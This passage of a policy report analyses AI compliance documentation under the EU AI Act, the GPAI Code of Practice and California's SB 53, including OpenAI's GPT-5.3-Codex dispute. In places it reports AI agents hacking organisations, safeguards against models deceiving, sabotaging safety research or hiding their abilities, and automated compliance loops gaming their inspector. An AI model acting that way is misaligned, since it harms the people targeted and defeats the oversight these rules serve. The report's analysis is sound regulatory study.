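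Among the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor (a "notified body"). Their providers can avoid this only by applying harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover the Act's technical requirements. Manufacturers of some AI products face a similar condition. EN 18286 doesn't cover risk management, data or accuracy, so if the rules applied today, a company selling remote face recognition would need an outside assessor. The recruitment company would not need one, even if it applied no standards.

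The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the law, and puts the CE mark on the product. Before sale, it also registers itself and the system in an EU database, with exceptions for certain systems (European Commission, *Article 49*). *Annex VIII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the entries, which start with the provider's name and address and later cover the system's purpose, a brief description of how it works, and where it is on sale.

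Most of the database will be public and machine-readable, so anyone will be able to count recruitment systems by country. But no field holds a risk estimate or a test result. To compare systems on risk, a reader has to open the instructions for use attached to each entry, which must describe the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks.

### What companies say about preparing

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. They spoke to people at civil society organisations and at small and large companies that develop or use AI systems, in sectors including banking, health care, manufacturing and the car industry. Most interviews lasted 38 to 55 minutes.

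Participants broadly supported the Act's aims. Companies complained about the quantity and repetition of documentation, since several laws can require overlapping reports with conflicting definitions. They were short of staff and money, and smaller firms expected to bear a disproportionate burden. They also had substantive objections, including that risk depends heavily on context, which makes classification hard, and that some industries already had comprehensive risk management standards. Civil society groups were more worried about loopholes and warned against weakening the law.

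Much of this sounds like extra paperwork that doesn't displace risk analysis. A bank that has to describe its credit model again for a second authority loses time but keeps the analysis. Hacker and colleagues did not measure how staff divided their hours, so they can't rule out displacement. They also found that some companies were learning and building internal expertise, so preparation may have prompted some analysis too.

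The study lists "vague compliance" and "calculated non-compliance" among the ways companies adapt. One would expect calculated non-compliance from a company that weighs the cost of complying against the chance of being caught. Companies also positioned themselves to reduce their exposure to the rules or avoided high-risk products altogether. Such a company may have removed a dangerous feature or only reworded the product's stated purpose, and the two changes can look alike in a register.

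Hacker and colleagues chose participants to represent different viewpoints, so their study is good evidence that these complaints and strategies exist, but not of how common they are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the project and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have brought in more companies with complaints. The interviews also took place shortly before the Commission proposed simplifying the Act in November 2025, at a time when companies had good reason to stress the burden. The companies were also describing duties that had not yet taken effect.

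Cost estimates have a similar weakness. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing one system takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500, and that compliance assessment can account for up to 17% of an AI project's total cost. These figures date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. Two and a half days may be enough to check a finished file, but not to design and run weeks of paired tests. A company that used such a figure as its whole budget would have no money set aside for the risk analysis.

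A more recent project turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for providers of recruitment software to work through. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) developed this toolkit with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and present it in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They illustrate it with a simplified example and leave empirical evaluation for later, so nobody yet knows whether it leads providers to find more risks.

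The project examined a provider that builds its product on another company's language model. The model might read the CVs, score the applicants and draw up the shortlist. The provider is legally responsible for the finished system, but the supplier knows what data went into the model and how it was tested, so the provider's staff may be unable to answer some questions in the file, however much time they spend. They can still run paired tests on the final ranking, which would reveal an age gap, but they may not be able to explain the gap or predict whether it will return after the supplier's next update.

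The amended Act tries to close this gap by requiring providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A different rule applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must normally share documentation and known failures, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not make that change. A sentence in the original provider's terms of use could therefore deprive the new provider of evidence it needs for its file.

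### Software that checks compliance

Companies without a lawyer can turn to online compliance checkers, most of which ask questions about an AI system and then report which duties apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 344,000 visits to one checker in May 2026. The researchers started from 45 checkers and selected 12 that were accessible, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the 2024 Act. The European Commission runs one of the 12, and most of the others belong to companies, non-profit organisations or universities.

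They then described six invented systems, including one that screened CVs, to the eight questionnaire-based checkers, which produced 48 reports. The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but often didn't establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, although many duties depend on that. Recommendations tended to restate the law instead of naming a next step or someone to carry it out. The checkers covered risk classification fairly consistently but more often left out data governance, robustness, cybersecurity and the fundamental rights impact assessment.

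Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools could create a "false sense of compliance". The omissions are the most worrying problem because a small company may treat the report as its to-do list. If the report omits data governance, the company may never ask why its training data contains so few older people who were hired. Vague advice is less harmful because it at least leads the reader back to the law.

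Two researchers coded the tools and reports separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't calculate how often they had agreed, so it is hard to know how far the results depend on their judgement. The six systems also can't provide an error rate for real products. Most were textbook cases, each chosen to represent one legal category, and the checkers may do worse on a borderline product.

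A questionnaire tool depends on the user's answers, and the study found that the checkers did little to validate them. COMPL-AI, one of the university tools, instead scores a model's results on benchmark tests. Those scores depend less on a company's claims, but they cover only what the benchmarks measure.

AIReg-Bench tested whether language models can read technical documentation and judge whether a system complies. Hardly any real documentation under the Act is public, so Marino and colleagues generated their own with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model first described fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it then planned whether and how the system would violate the article, and wrote a matching excerpt of documentation. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards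 compliance.

Six law students, law graduates and lawyers graded the excerpts. Three of them rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict grader and one unusually lenient one, and without them alpha rose to 0.786. In the most extreme case, an excerpt on risk management for a credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s. A provider's result could therefore depend heavily on who reads its file.

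Ten language models then graded the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, landing within one point of their median grade on 113 of the 120. Its agreement with that median was 0.863, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that it was more reliable than the experts, because their 0.651 measures agreement between individuals, while the median of three grades smooths out individual quirks. OpenAI's o3 mini was far more lenient, grading above the median on 54% of excerpts and below it on fewer than 2%. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but worse on the study's other measures. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well do better.

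The benchmark measures how well a reader can judge a system when its documentation is assumed to be true. None of the systems existed, so no grader, human or machine, could have discovered that the tests in an excerpt had never taken place. The experts' median plausibility rating was 4 out of 5, where a high score meant that a large company might realistically hand the text to its assessor. They also gave the highest compliance grade, 5, in 111 of 360 cases. These grades were not mistakes, since the experts had to judge the systems as described. But a small, cheap model was enough to write such a file, and an authority that reads only the file cannot tell whether the tests took place either.

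### When compliance becomes cheap

Cheaper compliance could also be good for safety. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that it weakens the case against regulating early. They disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI to take over many compliance tasks, such as running evaluations, compiling reports and monitoring for incidents. This would help start-ups most, since large firms can bear compliance costs more easily. They distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product, and don't expect automation to remove every cost.

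Software that drafts files or runs tests can free time for analysis, but it also makes it easier to produce a detailed file without that analysis, so a good file becomes weaker evidence that the provider did it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of providers analyse their risks properly. Of these, 90% produce a detailed and consistent file, compared with 20% of the others, because writing one without doing the analysis is slow. An authority that sees a good file can then be 91% confident that the provider did the analysis. If software raises the two shares to 95% and 90%, and providers are as careful as before, the authority's confidence should fall to 71%, barely more than the 70% it would have had without opening the file.

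O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do enough of the compliance work cheaply. Someone would have to decide when that had happened. If the test were whether experts accept the documentation, a model could pass by writing persuasive descriptions of analysis that never happened, as some of the AIReg-Bench excerpts might have done. A better test would give the software real systems with known faults and count how many of those faults it found and fixed.

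They also suggest that properly using compliance software could count as evidence of compliance. This is reasonable for software that runs tests and keeps logs, but using software that drafts text would show only that the company had bought it.

Marino and Lane (2026), who also worked on AIReg-Bench, give documents a smaller part in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*. They argue that AI systems have become too large and change too often for people to check by hand, and they want algorithms to monitor compliance throughout a system's life. One part, the Inspector, would diagnose violations, and another, the Mechanic, would repair them by changing the data, code, model or documentation. The two steps would repeat until the Inspector found no violation.

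This addresses a weakness of the file, which a single update can make out of date. It also requires more than a yes/no field or an overall score. For the Mechanic to use the Inspector's findings, the Inspector has to identify the specific fault, such as a faulty dataset, and the provision it violates.

Marino and Lane recognise that the Inspector depends on complete, current and verifiable information. If an important fact is missing, the Inspector may wrongly approve the system, which they consider an especially serious error. Some information may come from suppliers that the provider can't simply trust, and verifying it without direct access to their data is an open research problem. With the Inspector, the recruitment company would have the same trouble with its language model as it has with the ordinary file.

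Repeated repair and inspection can also make the Inspector's approval the target. Suppose the Inspector wrongly approves 5% of faulty versions, and the Mechanic tries 20 repairs that don't fix the fault. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This can happen even if the Mechanic is honest, because the process stops at the first approval. The danger is greater if the Mechanic can satisfy the Inspector by rewording the documentation, which takes much less work than retraining a model. Rerunning the paired tests on fresh applications after each repair would make a false approval less likely, but someone would still have to decide how large a remaining gap is acceptable.

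## Reporting a general-purpose model to the EU's AI Office

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, while those for providers of high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. The newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories in early 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

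Under the Code, a developer describes its model in short entries on the Model Documentation Form, but has to argue in the Model Report that the model's risks are acceptable.

### A form that describes the model

The *Model Documentation Form* starts with the provider's name and the release date. It then covers the model's size, inputs and outputs, licence and training data, and the computation and energy used in training. Many entries are tick boxes or numbers. Most text boxes have a recommended length, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process, and these lengths total about 3,000 words.

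The form has no field for how dangerous the model is. According to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the form covers the documentation that the Act requires for general-purpose models generally, while the safety chapter covers the extra documentation for models with systemic risk. Most entries, such as the maximum input size, are therefore plain facts rather than proxies for danger.

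The entry on bias, by contrast, calls for a description of any methods the developer used to address "identifiable biases" in the training data. A developer could truthfully write the recommended 200 words about a filter without having checked whether it reduced any bias.

The entry on computation is a simple measurement with legal consequences. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer whose first estimate is 1.02 × 10^25 has a reason to look for an estimation method that gives 0.98 × 10^25. The form makes this a little harder because it requires the method as well as the result.

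When the AI Office requests the form, it has to state a purpose and ask only for the items "strictly necessary" for its task, so a careless entry could go unread for years.

### The public summary of training content

Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used to train each model. Open-source developers must do this too, although they are exempt from much of the other documentation unless their model poses systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*). The Commission published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025 (Clifford Chance, *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, 2025).

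In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had provided only cursory information or none at all. A shortage of safety staff is unlikely to be the reason, because filling in the template requires no risk analysis. Legal caution may be a better explanation, since a fuller summary could help copyright holders sue the developer.

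The incentive models predict polished answers, but the problem here was missing answers. The gaps were easy to find because the summary is public. Only the AI Office could see a gap in a developer's confidential Model Report.

### A report that argues a case

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that sets out the Model Report. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks. The table compares some items in the Model Report with items in the form. The last column is an inference from the wording.

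| Document | Item | Can a developer answer truthfully without analysing risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Types of training data | Yes, by ticking boxes |
| Form | "How and why key design choices were made" | Yes, since the reasons may concern cost or performance |
| Report | How the developer intends the model to behave | Yes, if it already has a document to link to |
| Report | Results of all relevant model evaluations | No, it has to run the evaluations |
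| Report | At least five random inputs and outputs from each evaluation | No, for the same reason |
| Report | "A detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable | No, but it can write a persuasive one |
| Report | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | No, though a vague answer takes little work |

The item on intended behaviour mostly records work developers have already done. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already have model specifications and that the Code formalises the practice.

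The justification is the main part of the report. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help a novice produce a dangerous virus, because novices who used it in a trial failed. The Code also requires a safety margin, so the developer has to allow for the possibility that better prompting or more time would have changed the result. It then has to say what would undermine the argument, such as connecting the model to protein-design software, and it must update the report if that happens.

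The random samples let a reader check whether an evaluation worked. If the model scored badly because its tools kept crashing, the low score is weak evidence of what it can do. But five samples can miss such a problem. If crashes spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would include a spoiled run only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 96% for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the developer still draws them.

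If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late to avoid postponing a launch. In the meantime, it sends an interim report with its justification and any important changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results, so a model may be on sale for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

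Signatories also send the AI Office a general safety framework, for which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample wording with placeholders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that the example is not state of the art and doesn't make a developer's risks acceptable. A small company can save weeks of drafting by using the example, but it can also end up with fluent descriptions of processes it doesn't have.

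The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment under which developers decide who oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk. Its detailed checklist covers only this division of responsibilities. The same commitment requires managers to oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money and computing power, which bears much more directly on whether compliance fields displace risk analysis. The publication offers priorities for this requirement but no checklist, probably because it is easier to check who holds each role than to judge whether their resources are adequate.

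### Forecasting the next risk tier

One of the most demanding items is in the framework rather than the Model Report. For each risk that has tiers, the developer must estimate when it will "have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. Developers define the tiers themselves, but the tiers must be measurable and refer to what models can do, and there must be at least one that the model hasn't reached. All four risks named in the Code must have tiers, so a framework needs at least four forecasts. The signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed these forecasts in March 2026.

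The developer can give a forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and has to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Someone could write "6 to 24 months, because progress is hard to predict" with little thought. A better answer takes several steps to work out, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a developer's second tier for cyberattacks begins when a model breaks into a simulated company network in half of its attempts. The developer's last three models, released six months apart, succeeded in 5%, 12% and 26% of attempts. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, it is better to project the trend using the odds, which are successes divided by failures. These rose from about 0.05 to 0.14 to 0.35, or roughly 2.6-fold each time. At that pace, they would reach 1, a 50% success rate, a little under seven months after the latest model. This would take nine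 months if the odds only doubled every six months, or four and a half if they quadrupled.

The developer would then have to ask whether three models are enough to establish a trend, whether its next training run is unusually large, and whether its testers brought out the earlier models' full capabilities. It might settle on a range of four to nine months and explain why.

The narrower range is useful because the framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require. If the second tier's safeguards take eight months to build, the developer should start now. An estimate of 6 to 24 months makes the work look much less urgent.

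But the developer may prefer the vague answer. The Code requires it to act when risks are unacceptable or when it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. A developer that writes down an early date creates evidence against itself if it isn't ready by then. A late or very wide estimate is safer for the company, even if its researchers expect to reach the tier sooner.

Forecasts are easier to check than most judgements in a safety file, because the AI Office can compare last year's forecast with what the developer's models can do now. A range as wide as 6 to 24 months will usually turn out to be right, so a correct narrow range deserves more credit. With only about four forecasts per developer, though, it would take years to tell skill from luck.

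The developer also designs the tiers and runs the tests, so it could move a tier's boundary before a model reaches that tier. The Code requires a log that explains every change to the framework, so the AI Office could at least see the change and ask about it. Developers may draw on forecasts they make with competitors. This pools knowledge, but an industry-wide estimate is of little use for predicting what one company's next training run will produce.

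Information from ordinary use may improve the estimates, and the Code asks developers to make their best efforts to collect it for this purpose. The taskforce discussed on 17 July how such information could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### What the AI Office does with the answers

During the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these rules. The AI Office instead held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed with providers how they assess and reduce systemic risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the approach in this period as very cooperative.

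Conversation is a good way to review a document that makes an argument. For example, if a developer relies on a trial with novices, an official can ask why it didn't recruit trained biologists. The Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and plans to continue and perhaps intensify them.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August.

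| Requests in 2026 | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August | More than 30 AI companies | How they comply with EU copyright rules |
| August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft of the model, outside evaluators' access, use of outside safety advice, monitoring after release |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Incidents in which their AI agents hacked other organisations, and any effects in the EU |
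| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, where they affected the EU, changes in risk assessment and safety practices, and whether new models are harder to monitor |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the August requests in an interview with Euractiv but did not name the recipients. The copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published the training summary or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. Some providers received no safety questions because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them, she explained. Developers therefore have a reason to answer informal questions, but those that do aren't necessarily careful.

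The Model Report already has items on security, evaluators' access and whether outside advice influenced the decision to release. The AI Office may have thought the existing answers lacked detail. Or some recipients may not have submitted a report, because they never signed the Code or hadn't released a new model.

The October requests are the clearest public sign that officials read what developers send and sometimes reject it. The AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported the requests on 9 October.

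A month later, in November, the Commission asked more questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* from a report by the news site Rapporteur. One of them, about whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, overlaps with the Model Report. The Code's examples of what developers should tell the AI Office include a model whose written reasoning has become less legible to humans. But developers have to submit the report only when they put a model on the market, so there may be no report on a model they use only internally.

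On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, finding of a violation, fine, or use of its new power to evaluate a model.

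The two cases may also depend on the Act's scope. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, which happened during testing. The Act exempts research, but according to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the narrower reading is right, the AI Office can ask detailed questions about a released model but may have little power over what happens before release.

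### Inquiry or self-declaration

These events support the view that a form can start an inquiry. A developer can write in its Model Report that it monitors its models and responds to problems. When the AI Office then asks how many incidents occurred and what the company changed afterwards, an honest answer has to include numbers, dates and decisions. A developer that changed nothing would find this awkward to admit. The AI Office can also compare the answer with what the developer wrote before.

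The AI Office has far fewer documents to read than the authorities that will supervise high-risk systems. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. Developers normally update the report on their most capable models every six months. If 15 providers each have one such model, the AI Office would receive about 30 reports a year, plus those for new releases. It could read them all, but its staff may not be able to recognise an empty argument. The same experts wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that the computation threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

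The weakness of this view is that hacking incidents that made headlines worldwide prompted the October and November questions. No inquiry is publicly known to have started because of a weak paragraph in a Model Report. The August questions are better evidence for the view, because they covered ordinary items such as evaluators' access, but the AI Office sent them only a few weeks after the incidents.

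Critics also point out that the AI Office still depends on what developers tell it. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent European leaders an open letter, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament also signed. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' "self-declarations", and they call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. The objection also applies to the follow-up questions, because the developer counts its own incidents and describes its own improvements.

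The Code does give the AI Office some evidence from outside the company. Developers must include any available reports from independent evaluators, and they can have evaluators tell the AI Office directly how much access they were given. But developers choose the evaluators, and in certain cases they may use none if they explain why.

So far the critics have the stronger case. When a developer gives a thin answer, follow-up questions force it to do the missing work or admit that it didn't. They are much less effective at exposing a false answer. To detect one, the AI Office would need its own tests, an informant or an independent evaluator. It has the power to run such tests, and according to Mätzler it has set up a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing.

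Outsiders can't tell whether compliance fields displace risk analysis in these reports because the reports are confidential. The AI Office receives them unredacted, except where national security laws that apply to the developer require redactions. Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. Some developers publish their frameworks, and OpenAI addresses the EU's and California's requirements in a single document, but a framework describes a company's general method, not why the company considered a particular model safe enough to release.

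So nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can tell whether developers reuse justifications across models, whether their forecasts come true, or whether the reports have become more thorough since the dialogues began. The best evidence that the Model Report prompts analysis would be a developer delaying a release because it couldn't write a convincing justification. Under the current rules, the public might see the delay but would have no reason to connect it with the report.

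## Complying with California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53 makes developers publish much of what the EU's AI Office receives in confidence. Anyone can compare a developer's frontier AI framework with the developer's report on a new model and look for gaps. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done this several times in the law's first year. It has accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which OpenAI denies.

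### What the law fixes and what developers decide

The law lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from its own internal use of a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for the approach. The sentence "We may ask outside experts for advice" may well satisfy the item on outside evaluators, because it describes how a company uses them.

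| Duty of a large developer | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Ten subjects and a yearly review | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and how precisely to describe them |
| Follow the framework | A penalty for departing from it | What the framework promises |
| Report on each new model | Seven basic entries and four summaries | The length and format of the summaries, and how to judge when a modified model needs a new report |
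| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | How much to state at all |
| Publish material changes to the framework | A 30-day limit and a duty to give reasons | When and how to change it |

Most of the seven basic entries are plain facts, such as the release date. The four summaries cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps the developer took to follow its framework. Developers can put all of this in the system card they would probably have published anyway. In the law's opening findings, the Legislature called for "standardized" reporting, but the law standardises only the subjects that developers must cover. Two developers can both comply even if they define their risk tiers differently and test for different things.

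The Legislature left so much open because AI changes so fast that early rules may turn out to be bad, while waiting may leave the public exposed (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and lets the government check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

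But the law makes precise promises risky. Suppose one developer's framework promises outside evaluators three weeks with every new model, and another's promises to seek outside input "where appropriate". If both give evaluators two weeks, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has an incentive to write as vaguely as the ten required subjects allow. Customers and researchers push companies to be more specific, and the EU's Code of Practice requires measurable tiers.

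New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties (METR, 2026). The Illinois law, enacted in mid-2026, also requires large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year (KPMG, 2026). An auditor can check whether the developer with the three-week promise kept it, but will have trouble finding a breach of a commitment that applies only "where appropriate".

### Separate documents for the law

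Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework. Both companies kept these safety policies and wrote another document for California's SB 53. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026.

When Anthropic announced its document, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives similar reasons. It says the Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The *Frontier Governance Framework*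 also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

These are sensible reasons. A company that puts an experimental idea into a binding document could be penalized if it drops the idea before updating the document. Companies also revise their policies often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026. But flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53 lets a developer change its binding framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

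Critics think the companies wanted to promise less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance document "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy. She writes that it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the document, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

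In February 2026, Anthropic also changed its voluntary policy, dropping its commitment to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, however, that the company did not lower any existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports. The table compares the four documents. Its entry on Anthropic's earlier thresholds comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

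| | Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic's own policy | OpenAI's governance framework | OpenAI's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Written for SB 53 and other rules | Voluntary | Written for SB 53 and the EU's Code | Company policy |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control | Extreme risks, including CBRN weapons and automated AI research | Cyberattacks, CBRN threats, manipulation, loss of control | The most serious risks, including cyberattacks; not loss of control, according to the Midas Project |
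| Levels | Tiers of capability | Capability thresholds in the 2025 version | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Ratings that include "High" and "Critical" |
| Trigger for safeguards | None that binds, according to Gallagher | Until February 2026, reaching a threshold | OpenAI's judgement that the remaining risk is too high | For some safeguards, a "High" cybersecurity rating; OpenAI disputes whether that is enough |
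| What must follow | Nothing specific, according to Gallagher | Until February 2026, set safeguards or a pause; since then, existing safeguards and non-binding goals | No release until further measures reduce the risk enough | Protection against deception and sabotage by the model |

Gallagher's criticism also fits much of OpenAI's governance framework. The framework describes its tiers in some detail. For example, a model in Tier 2 for cyberattacks can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while one in Tier 3 can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But the framework lists no safeguards specific to any tier. OpenAI promises to use "appropriate" safeguards and not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It doesn't define those levels by tier, so it could release a Tier 3 model if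 it judged the safeguards good enough.

OpenAI's most precise promises in the document concern paperwork. It promises to publish material changes within 30 days, assess the framework at least every 12 months, and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. An auditor could check these promises from dates alone. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek outside experts' input, so releasing a model without that input would not break a promise.

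Even if OpenAI did only what the document commits it to, it would have to do some real analysis of each model. Before release, it tests every covered model for signs that the model has reached a new tier. It treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting might bring out more. It also commits to explaining in writing why the risk is acceptable, as the EU's Code requires.

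The voluntary policies also retain some legal force because SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements extends beyond the binding framework. If a company claimed in a voluntary policy to use a safeguard that it didn't have, the state could act on the false claim. But a company that truthfully describes its plans and later abandons them hasn't necessarily made a false statement.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

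OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do significant damage. OpenAI hadn't yet published its governance framework, so the Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework and argued that SB 53 had made it binding.

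OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have safeguards meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure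 long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

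OpenAI departed from its framework if a High rating alone triggers the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, whether it departed depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the company can't measure well, so how it handles that uncertainty matters a great deal. Three months later, OpenAI wrote in its governance framework that it had sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they did. It gave this as an example of caution, not as a general rule. Had it treated long-range autonomy the same way, GPT-5.3-Codex might have needed the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading.

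The timing also weakens OpenAI's case. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model with a High cybersecurity rating, so it was the first release that the rule could have delayed or made more expensive. A clarification a year earlier would have been more convincing, because OpenAI would not have known which model would benefit from it. According to Gallagher, the introduction to the safety report referred to "activating associated safeguards", but OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, so someone who read only the introduction could have got the wrong idea.

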